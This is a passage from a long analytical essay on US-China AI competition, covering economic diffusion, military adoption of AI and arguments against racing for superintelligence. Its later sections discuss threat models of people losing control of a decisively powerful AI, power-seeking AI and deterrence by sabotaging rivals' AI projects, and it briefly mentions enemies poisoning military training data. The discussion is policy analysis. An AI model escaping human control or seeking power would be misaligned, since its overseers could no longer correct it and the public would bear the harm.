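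Kahl expects American companies to keep the lead in advanced AI services. They control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, against about 10 per cent for Chinese companies, so they can train larger models and serve more customers. But he finds the best Chinese models already almost as good for drafting text, translating, writing routine code or answering customers' questions. Chinese companies could therefore win much of the world market with cheaper systems while also pulling ahead in industry at home. He calls the result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

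Kahl thinks American policy has made this split more likely. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl fears Chinese companies will use such chips to spread slightly weaker technology around the world and build it into machines, even if they never catch up at the frontier.

Caixin's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) predicts a different split, in which hardware divides into separate American and Chinese systems but models continue to cross borders. Officials can count chips and stop them at a port, but they cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and they would struggle to detect distillation. This makes the Chinese half of Kahl's forecast more believable, because tighter chip controls would not remove models already in use.

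The forecast also depends on cheaper models remaining good enough for most customers. Few companies need the world's best model to summarise a contract. But if frontier models began to do valuable work that cheaper ones could not do at all, customers would have a reason to pay for them, and the American share of the market could grow again. Kahl's evidence is about tasks that both countries' models already handle well.

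### Does China spread technology badly or well?

Kahl and Mitre say in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States has fallen behind in manufacturing. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and is developing "dark factories", which run day and night without human workers. In the podcast episode *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discussed this as a contest to put digital technology to use in the physical world, and Kahl thought China was best placed to win it.

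*The Bitter Lessons*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also describes applying AI as central to Chinese strategy. China is investing in robots, drones and self-driving cars, releasing open models that follow closely behind American ones, and adapting today's models for businesses, especially factories. The first two efforts help each other, because a company that makes robots needs capable models that are cheap to run.

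Ding lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt, based partly on a 2019 report from Alibaba's research institute. Graylin, however, puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54 per cent, which makes Ding's evidence on this point look out of date. But a national total doesn't show how many ordinary factories have robots, and a robot that repeats one weld all day may use no AI.

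Even a large Chinese lead in robots might not prove Kahl right. The historian Victor Seow, another reviewer of Ding's book, summarises the Japanese case by saying that computers did not change Japan's service industries enough to raise productivity across the economy. China could repeat that pattern if AI transformed its car plants but left its hospitals, shops and offices much as they were. Ding already treats China's successes with high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions to a generally slow record, and robots would be a third, much bigger exception.

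Figures on the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, still show the United States ahead, but they vary a great deal. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, reports official Chinese figures for December 2025 showing that 602 million people, or 42.8 per cent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the previous six months. The Wire China (2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that only 16.3 per cent of people in China used one in 2025. These figures answer almost the same question but differ by a factor of more than two and a half, probably because the two organisations count users differently.

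The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in November 2025 that 54.6 per cent of working-age adults in the United States had adopted generative AI. The Chinese percentage covers the whole population, including small children and the very old, so the true gap is narrower than 12 points. Use is also growing faster in China, where it rose by 25 percentage points in a year according to official figures, compared with about 10 in the United States.

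The number of users is a poor measure of how much work they do with AI. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), based on a survey of chatbot users, found that use in China was broad but shallow. The Wire China reports that Alibaba, Tencent and other companies were offering people cash at the Chinese new year to try their products, and concludes that China has plenty of good models but too little demand for them. Foreign developers have been keener. By mid-2025 Chinese models were downloaded more than any other country's on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

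Business surveys are harder still to compare. Wang (2026), in *Distinct Chinese pathway for AI growth highlighted*, a report in the state-run China Daily, says that 87 per cent of Chinese companies planned to increase their investment in AI in 2025, which measures intentions rather than use. In a survey by InterChina and Rockwell Automation, cited by PIM China, 79 per cent of respondents were investigating industrial AI for production, but only 34 per cent had reached a pilot or a full rollout. Rockwell sells factory automation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The 34 per cent also combines firms trying AI on one machine with firms using it throughout a plant.

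Ding told UBS that when 90 per cent of businesses say they are "using AI", the figure is more misleading than informative, because each respondent decides what "using" means. He would rather track job advertisements for AI engineers and the amount of text and data that firms pay to have models process. No comparison of the two countries on those measures has yet settled his argument with Kahl. The cloud figures, now eight years old, are still among his best evidence about businesses.

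### AI Plus

China's government has accepted much of Ding's argument. The State Council's AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025, is meant to spread AI through manufacturing, energy, health care, finance and retail. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee also recommended wider use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance under the next five-year plan.

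According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, when Beijing sets such a target, local governments quickly follow with their own mandates and funding. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to help bring its robots into local car factories. American Affairs lists other tools, including industry funds, rules that require public bodies to buy AI, and vouchers that help companies pay for computing. Washington intervenes less in software, while American law slows the construction of power lines, data centres and factories.

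Some of this is diffusion policy in Ding's sense, such as a voucher that any small firm can spend on computing, which helps AI spread widely. Some of it, such as a large investment in one robot company, resembles the leading-sector policy he criticises. Ding observes that the benefits of diffusion go to many scattered businesses, whereas leading-sector policies have a small group of obvious beneficiaries, which may explain why governments find leading-sector policies easier to pursue.

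The published results mostly measure activity. Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) reports an official estimate that China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That figure measures the size of the industry that sells AI, but doesn't measure what buyers gained. By early 2026 China's internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, with state-linked organisations behind nearly a quarter of them, but a registered service may have few users.

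Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6 per cent of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025. A digital upgrade need not involve AI, but the figure suggests that big Chinese manufacturers now have some of the sensors and electronic records that AI systems need, which Ding's older evidence showed to be lacking. The figure covers large firms, however, and Ding's theory is mainly about whether small firms follow.

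In *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, Zhu (2026) finds that AI is moving into core production but is still at an early stage there, held back by shortages of good data and engineering. Wang likewise reports that many companies struggle to turn promising pilots into measurable productivity gains. The plan is only a year old and could hardly have solved these problems yet, but so far they are the ones Ding's theory predicts.

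American reformers generally don't propose copying the plan. A contributor to a discussion at Harvard Kennedy School argued that the United States lacks the institutions for China's model of state investment and should instead pay for retraining, support robotics start-ups and use government purchasing to bring AI into factories and public services. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants the United States to build more power stations and revive its manufacturing. He warns that China might otherwise do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

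### If AI could do a worker's whole job

Ding's history may not apply to a technology that can do the work of spreading itself. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility in a single question at the end of their review, asking whether AI is different because it replaces workers. Ding's published reply deals with other objections.

Electricity spread slowly because a factory owner had to rearrange the building, buy new machines and find people who understood them. An AI system that could do an accountant's entire job would need much less preparation, because it could read the same emails, use the same software and answer to the same manager. A small firm with no engineers could rent one, because the skills would come with the product. The firm could also ask the system to tidy its records and connect its old software, two of the tasks that now slow adoption.

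If this happened, skill infrastructure would matter far less and compute would matter far more, because the number of AI workers a country could employ would depend on the chips available to run them. The United States has about seven times China's compute by Kahl's figures, so it could turn a lead in models into a lead in economic output within a few years. The economic argument would then be much closer to Aschenbrenner's. China would keep its advantage longest in physical work, where each AI worker would also need a robot.

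Some delays would remain even then. Hospitals and banks would have to decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. Governments might protect the jobs at risk, and Wei and Solingen criticise Ding for giving too little attention to such political barriers. Ding warns that one serious accident could set adoption back by years, as happened with nuclear power. Any of these could slow adoption even in a country with excellent training and no shortage of engineers.

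Studies from 2026 find the familiar gap between use and results. PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, reports that many have adopted AI intensively without yet seeing measurable returns, and that a small group captures most of the value. Ding's theory would predict this, because firms differ in how well they can reorganise around a new tool. Citi found measurable efficiency gains among Chinese chatbot users, especially heavy users who trusted the technology with harder tasks, but described job disruption as still largely theoretical.

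These surveys count against the claim that AI already spreads without reorganisation. They are a poor test of the stronger claim, because most of the companies and users surveyed used assistants that help with parts of a job. A better test would be to watch small firms with no technical staff. If their output rose soon after they rented an AI worker, without new managers, new software or retraining, then Ding's timescale of decades would be wrong for AI.

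## The case that armies and governments decide what a technology is worth

Armed forces find it harder than businesses to adopt a technology, because they can seldom test it under real conditions and an enemy will be trying to make it fail. Several political scientists who study war therefore expect the same technology to give some countries far more power than others, depending on their doctrine, training, organisation, command and political aims. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) gives a short version of this view: "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability." If they are right, better American models could give the United States a large military advantage over China, a small one or none.

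### How armies use their weapons

In *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (2006) argues that the main cause of success in battle is force employment, the doctrine and tactics an army follows in using its troops and weapons. By 1914, he writes, firepower had become so lethal that it was suicidal for masses of soldiers to cross open ground. Later weapons mostly increased the distance at which exposed soldiers could be killed.

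Since 1918 the best armies have protected themselves with what Biddle calls the modern system. Their soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small independent groups while other soldiers fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together. Commanders defend in depth, hold reserves and concentrate their forces only at chosen points. The system is difficult to learn, and it requires political and social compromises that some governments will not make. Biddle concludes that new weapons have widened the gap between armies that master the system and armies that do not, but have changed the results surprisingly little when both sides have mastered it.

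Suppose two armies each have 1,000 vehicles, but one leaves 800 exposed and the other only 100. An attacker whose sensors find 30 per cent of exposed vehicles will find 240 in the first army and 30 in the second. If AI doubles the detection rate, the attacker will find another 240 in the first army but only another 30 in the second. The same improvement is therefore worth eight times as much against the army that hides badly. This reasoning could fail if AI became able to find vehicles under cover, because hiding would then protect the second army much less.

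Biddle limits his theory to large conventional wars on land. Ships and aircraft would do much of the fighting over Taiwan, and a ship on the open ocean has few places to hide, so his theory applies best to the fighting that would follow a Chinese landing. More broadly, he warns against ranking countries by their equipment, because the standard measures of military capability predict the results of wars no better than a coin toss.

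### Which armies adopt an innovation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to explain which countries will take up an innovation at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that this depends on adoption capacity, the money and organisational flexibility that a military needs to take up the innovation. The cost depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Flexibility is harder to observe, so Horowitz looks at how broadly a military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is, since old organisations accumulate people with a stake in existing methods.

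Rich countries have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits. When it is cheap but disrupts those habits, newer or more flexible organisations gain on the established powers. Suicide bombing, for example, cost little, yet several older militant groups with settled methods never took it up. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and disruptive, so very few navies mastered them and the leaders stayed ahead for decades. An innovation that is cheap and easy to absorb spreads quickly and gives nobody a lasting lead.

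AI fits more than one of these descriptions. Training a frontier model is expensive, but companies pay most of the cost, and an army can run an open-weight model cheaply. An army can use AI to sort maintenance records with almost no change to how it works, but using it to plan operations would change the jobs of thousands of staff officers and perhaps make some of them unnecessary. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that AI for paperwork will spread to all armies, while AI for command will favour whichever country is more willing to reorganise.

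It also helps explain why the NSA could use Mythos so soon. The agency already employed people to find flaws in software, and the model gave them a better tool for that work. By contrast, an army that wanted to replace its tank brigades with drones would have to retrain most of its soldiers and overcome the objections of its tank officers.

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes past resistance of this kind. Many European states refused to copy Napoleon's mass armies even after his victories, because such armies threatened the hierarchy of their officer corps. The American air force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it to change.

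They add that a major innovation changes the value of what each country already has. Railways favoured countries with the materials for steel, and AI may favour those with many good scientists while making a large population less important for military strength. An innovation can also create new sources of power, such as the ability to use large amounts of compute. In their account, two countries with identical models could therefore gain unequally even if both adopted them at the same speed.

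### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply an economic argument to AI in war. When something becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. They argue that AI makes it easier to predict, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, and so raises demand for reliable data and clear judgement.

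Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. For example, a drone's camera supplies data, and a model predicts that a shape under the trees is a rocket launcher. Someone then has to judge whether destroying it is worth the risk to a nearby farmhouse, and a crew fires or holds fire. If the model finds 500 possible launchers a day where analysts used to find 20, the army has to make 25 times as many judgements, unless it can write a rule in advance that covers them.

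Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation where goals are clear and data is plentiful, as in logistics and administration. Automation is dangerous when goals are clear but data is poor, because a machine may fire at the wrong target. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines need to work together. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and clear goals, so they leave these tasks to humans.

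*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) compares war with eight conditions that an economist and a computer scientist had identified as favourable to machine learning. War meets few of them. One condition is that the relationship a model learns should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will make that relationship change faster and so weaken one of the conditions it needs to work well.

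An enemy can deliberately make the problem worse by feeding false data to a model, adopting tactics missing from the training data, or moving its launchers next to hospitals so that every strike causes an argument among the attacker's allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect conflicts involving AI to be slow and disputed. Their abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, contrasts this with visions of "rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in military power".

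### France and Germany in 1940

When Germany defeated France in 1940, the two armies had much the same technology. Daniels and Chang mention the German victory as the usual example of an army that adapted its organisation to motor vehicles and radios. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks in the campaign and more than 3,000 French ones, not including those of France's allies.

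| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Tank quality | The heavy Char B1 bis had 60 mm of armour, which the standard German anti-tank gun could rarely pierce from the front | About 60 per cent were light Panzer I and II tanks, with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon |
| Turret crew | Usually one man, who commanded, loaded and fired | Three men in the Panzer III and IV, so the commander could concentrate on the battle |
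| Radios | None in most of the tanks that supported infantry | At least a receiver in nearly every tank |
| Organisation | About half the tanks in separate battalions that supported infantry | Ten armoured divisions, which also had motorised infantry, artillery and engineers |
| Command | Detailed orders from above, with pauses to coordinate artillery | Commanders near the front, with freedom to choose how to carry out an order |

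The French high command sent its best mobile forces into Belgium and the Netherlands, where it expected the main attack. But seven of the ten German armoured divisions came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May with heavy air support and reached the English Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies to the north.

The French had a chance to respond on 14 May, when their 3rd Armoured Division, which had some of the best tanks in the world, was close to the German bridgehead at Sedan. Its corps commander cancelled the planned attack and spread the tanks along a front of about 20 kilometres to block roads. Other orders reached the troops too late, after the situation had changed. The headquarters of the supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio of its own.

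This outcome disproves the idea that the side with more and better-armoured tanks must win. It also fits Biddle's theory, since the Germans concentrated their forces and the French had put their main reserve in the wrong place. But besides its organisation, Germany had the stronger air force, a plan that took the French by surprise, and a technical advantage in radios that French industry could have matched. Historians cannot rerun the campaign with a better French plan and the same French doctrine, so they cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

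Frieser shows that much of the German army's success came from improvisation rather than a well-tested theory of armoured war, and that some tank commanders advanced further than their superiors wanted. According to Biddle, most German planners had expected a long war of attrition. If German generals could not predict how well their own methods would work, outside observers today should be cautious about predicting which country will make better use of AI.

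The similarity between the two sides also limits the case. France had tanks, radios and aircraft, and could have organised them differently. The dominance doctrine is about a leader with systems that its rival lacks and could not build for years. The campaign is strong evidence that organisation can outweigh a moderate advantage in equipment, but it does not show how much organisation helps against an enemy several generations ahead.

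### China's army under party control

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. Xi Jinping has removed many of the PLA's most senior officers. In October 2025 the party expelled nine of them, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

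Both Zhang and Liu had fought on the border with Vietnam, which made them unusual, because almost nobody now serving in the PLA has fought a large battle. China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, and the border fighting that followed had ended by about 1990.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) explains how political control can weaken an army. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict realistic training and discourage communication between units. These practices make the modern system almost impossible, because it depends on junior leaders who act without waiting for permission. They would also make it harder to use AI in difficult cases. An officer who fears an investigation has good reason to follow an AI's recommendation even when it looks wrong, or to refer every decision to a superior.

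However, purges do not always slow reform. Eisenhower had to overrule his own air force to get missiles, and a leader with Xi's power could force through a change that established officers resist. Party control might even suit some kinds of military AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that when people can specify a judgement in advance, one person at the top can use machines to apply it to many situations. A missile campaign against known air bases is close to such a case, and the PLA has had decades to prepare for one particular war. The party's distrust of its officers would matter more after the first strikes, when units had lost contact and the plan no longer matched events.

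The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, describes China as moving quickly, deploying autonomous drones and drawing civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. One of its examples is DeepSeek's role in modernising the PLA's health care infrastructure. This is closer to administration than to command in battle, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to work well in administration for almost any organisation. In 2020 they asked whether the PLA had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to use AI in wartime. Procurement alone doesn't show whether it does, because an army can look formidable before it has to fight, as the French army did.

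### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The United States has the best AI models and more recent experience of war than China, but it struggles to put those models into service. In an interview for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well the armed forces assimilate it. His point was that a military that cannot assimilate AI cannot benefit from it, however much is available.

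In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now a greater risk than moving imperfectly. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the largest obstacle was turning a prototype into a system that people trust in operations. That requires clean data, secure places to run the system, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to older systems built without AI in mind.

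Preparing the data alone could take years. Daniels and Chang explain that an army with many sensors still has to label the data, clean it and combine formats from different platforms. It must then keep checking the data, in case an enemy has planted examples that train the model to make mistakes.

Another weakness is that most military AI works only online, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides access only through the cloud, so troops cannot build its models into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it was still at an early stage.

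The Pentagon also depends on companies that can refuse its demands. Anthropic was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million contract. Talks later broke down because the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Yet officials at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, argued that they needed the company's Mythos model.

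This dispute fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory. Every AI system contains somebody's judgement about what it may do, and the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whose it should be. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government. The Cipher Brief exaggerates the difference when it concludes that China can put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. Access to a model is only the first step, and Ding finds that China is slow to share technology between civilian industry and the military. But one contract dispute could outlast an American lead of a few months, whereas Beijing could settle a similar dispute by issuing an order.

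### A capability needs an attainable aim

An army can use a technology well and still gain little from it if the government asks for something that force cannot achieve. Germany beat France in six weeks, but Hitler had no reliable way to make Britain accept his terms, and the war continued. Lindsay (2024) warns in *The More Dismal Science* that better tactics do not necessarily produce better strategy.

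He uses a standard model in which two governments bargain over something both want, and either can go to war instead. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10 points. Each side expects 40 points from war, so both prefer to war any peaceful division that gives the first country between 40 and 60.

Now suppose secret AI weapons raise the first country's chance of winning to 80 per cent. That country expects 70 points from war and will accept no less in a deal. Its rival would concede up to 90 if it knew about the weapons. But the rival still believes the odds are even and offers at most 60, so they fight. The weapons have made the first country stronger but have also caused a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Revealing them might prevent the war, but it could also show the rival how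 to counter them.

Relying on automated force can also make a government look unwilling to accept casualties. Lindsay observes that a government that fights only with machines might be choosing the most effective weapon, or it might be unwilling to risk any lives. A rival that suspects the second has a reason to hold out, or to attack civilians to test the government's resolve.

How much an AI lead helps the United States therefore depends on what Washington wants from China. Persuading Beijing that an invasion of Taiwan would fail is a limited aim, because China only has to refrain from invading. If Washington demanded that China give up advanced AI for good, Beijing might fight even against poor odds. Daniels and Chang also suggest that if AI could decisively shape public opinion, China might try to absorb Taiwan through propaganda instead of force, and better American targeting systems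 would do little to stop that.

### If AI could do the planning and judging

All three theories come from a time when people did the planning. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that a sufficiently advanced AI would supply the missing doctrine, staff work and judgement, so an army with mediocre officers could fight as if it had excellent ones.

Some of the older arguments have weakened. In 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction" and described all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction. Mythos already does more than label its inputs, since it builds its own attacks. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of the field that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough compute and data. They also observe that people have found ways to measure success in more and more kinds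 of problem.

Pruet and colleagues offer planning as a case in which a modest improvement could have a sudden effect. Suppose an army leaves a port lightly defended. Seizing it looks attractive for the first seven moves, but on the eighth the defender cuts the attacker's supply line. A planner who looks only six moves ahead would fall into a trap that one looking ten moves ahead would avoid. The side that sees further can therefore set traps its opponent cannot recognise. Pruet and colleagues still consider it an open question whether AI will surpass people at devising strategy, and the answer bears on whether a decisive advantage is possible.

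War is still hard to learn about through measurement. Commanders could train a model on millions of simulated battles, but each simulation would include assumptions about how the enemy behaves. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on American missile defence partly for this reason. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. A more intelligent system might adapt faster than that software, but its owners would have little proof of this in advance.

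"Judgement" also has two meanings. It can mean skill at weighing evidence and choosing a course of action, in which AI may well overtake most officers. Goldfarb and Lindsay use it mainly to mean deciding what outcomes are worth, including how many deaths a government will accept for an island. An AI could advise on this, and might give better advice than a cabinet, but its intelligence would not give it the authority to decide. A government could delegate that authority, but it would then have to settle which goals and limits to give the machine. Washington and Anthropic have already struggled to agree on limits for much less capable systems.

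Gamelin might have done better in 1940 with an AI staff. French pilots reported German columns in the Ardennes before the attack on the Meuse, and a good model could have connected their reports and drafted new orders within minutes. But Gamelin would have had to believe a warning that contradicted his plan, most of his tanks had no radio to receive the orders, and moving the reserve would still have taken days.

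Modern armies would face similar limits. To use an AI system in war, they would need communications that could survive an attack, enough ammunition, and people who had practised working with the system. Their allies would have to agree to operations planned by a machine whose reasoning they could not check. A country could make these preparations before its AI became good enough, but only if its leaders trusted forecasts of AI progress enough to spend money and disrupt careers early.

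## The case that racing for a decisive lead defeats its purpose

Ding, Biddle and Horowitz give reasons to doubt that better AI would let one country dominate another, but some other critics of racing accept for the sake of argument that it would. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They conclude that racing would endanger the United States in three ways. China would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. Even if China held back, the United States might lose control of the system. If the United States kept control, the few people who ran the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which would make a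 coup far easier.

The title refers to the American atomic bomb project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to build AGI first.

If superintelligence were not decisive, a country that came second could still defend itself and catch up later, so the main reason for racing would disappear. On this argument, racing is therefore a mistake whether or not superintelligence is decisive.

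### Possible ways out of the dilemma

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States might race without much risk of war.

(1) China has not realised what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.

(2) The United States hides how close it is to success, which they think is unlikely because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

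(3) China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather compete than attack. But then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

They also argue that better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal an American model, the lead disappears, and if they can't, China may see force as its only option. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder but would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

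Their answer to the first condition leaves out two possibilities. Beijing might ignore superintelligence today and take it seriously in three years, and an American government that expected this might want to finish first. A government might also want superintelligence for reasons that have little to do with China, such as medicine or economic growth.

A country might also avoid provoking its rival by building its lead slowly. Katzke and Futerman reply that the losing country would see the danger early enough to interfere, and that gradual gains would spread across borders before any country got far ahead. But slow progress also gives a rival no obvious moment to attack. If each American model were only slightly better than the last, a Chinese leader would have to risk war over a small improvement, and could always wait for the next one.

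The largest gap in this argument is that a lead can be valuable without being decisive, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that better AI would benefit a country even if it never led to domination. They do not call pursuing these benefits a race, because there is no finish line and the countries behind can catch up. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary American policy of staying ahead in technology.

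The dilemma is therefore a good argument against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, but a much weaker one against chip controls or better cyber tools. In practice, it is hard to distinguish a crash programme from more limited efforts. Chinese officials might not be able to tell a data centre that trains a better coding assistant from one that trains a weapon.

### Losing control of the winner's AI

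Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of people losing control of a superintelligence is higher if the technology is decisive, though they do not estimate how likely this is. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the country that built it, so losing control of it would do more harm. The system would also have to be far better than every other advanced AI, so its abilities would probably have grown very fast. Its developers would then have little time to replace methods of control designed for weaker systems.

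Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the problem with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any time, a developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability, and it is safe as long as the AI it has built is below that level. When tests show that the next model would exceed that level, the developer has to stop until safety research catches up. A country determined to win would find it hard to stop, so the tests would lose most of their value.

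Racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If researchers would normally have twelve months to study a model before a better one replaced it, and racing doubled the pace of progress, they would have six.

Advocates of racing can reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety work, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may need AI systems to do part of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is a serious argument where technical research is concerned. But they point out that addressing several of the dangers requires laws, public debate or agreements between governments, which faster AI development does little to speed up.

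If they are right, loss of control also reduces the value of winning. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to turn a lead of months into dominance, but it also raises the chance that no government will control the result.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with the political scientist Matthew Rendall, discusses this danger alongside two older ones: a country that starts an arms race may be overtaken by its rival, and it may provoke a war. The risk of being overtaken matters because many American arguments for racing rest on the assumption that the United States will win if it tries hard. At most one country can win, and an American sprint could push China to try harder too.

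Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey shows that concern is common in the field, but it doesn't measure how much racing adds to the danger.

They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. He assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and then either pressure Beijing into accepting safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. He also assumes Washington would want to use its lead this way, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

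### Whether a rival would attack first

A preventive war is a war that a country starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make such an attack more or less likely and apply them to AGI. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end and, at the high end, that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

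Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a large AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over computing work that looks harmless.

That could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government that expected to lose its independence might accept one too. Katzke and Futerman add that China might hope to keep an attack limited by using cyber operations or conventional weapons. A limited attack is more tempting because it seems less likely to provoke a nuclear response. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes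 a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

Simulations suggest that beliefs about AI affect how people respond. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on a sudden AGI breakthrough, participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive American response. Players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

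Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND research that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a problem for people who advise governments, because officials who understand the technology might regulate it more carefully but might also be more willing to attack a rival that is about to build it. Clark still thinks most people would prefer to inform officials.

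### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a system in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI.

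In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the proposal, a state would first sabotage a rival's superintelligence project covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb or shell the project only as a last resort. If every major power expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be cheaper than a race and more likely to succeed.

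Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack. MAIM requires a government to act before the dangerous system exists, so it must judge what a rival is doing inside its data centres. Satellites can be used to count missiles and aircraft, but even AI developers find it hard to measure what their own systems can do. A government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a dangerous model, especially if the rival had begun to hide its work.

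Governments would also need to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. Suppose Washington thinks the limit is an AI that can run a whole research laboratory, while Beijing thinks it is an AI that can do half of the laboratory's work. An American company could pass the Chinese limit without anyone in Washington considering it provocative. Governments would have to revise even a clear limit as the technology changed, and the threat would fail if some important official did not know of the limit or did not believe in it.

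Sabotage would work best while frontier training depends on a few enormous sites. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same training with less equipment, and developers may also learn to spread it across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect that MAIM would at most delay superintelligence.

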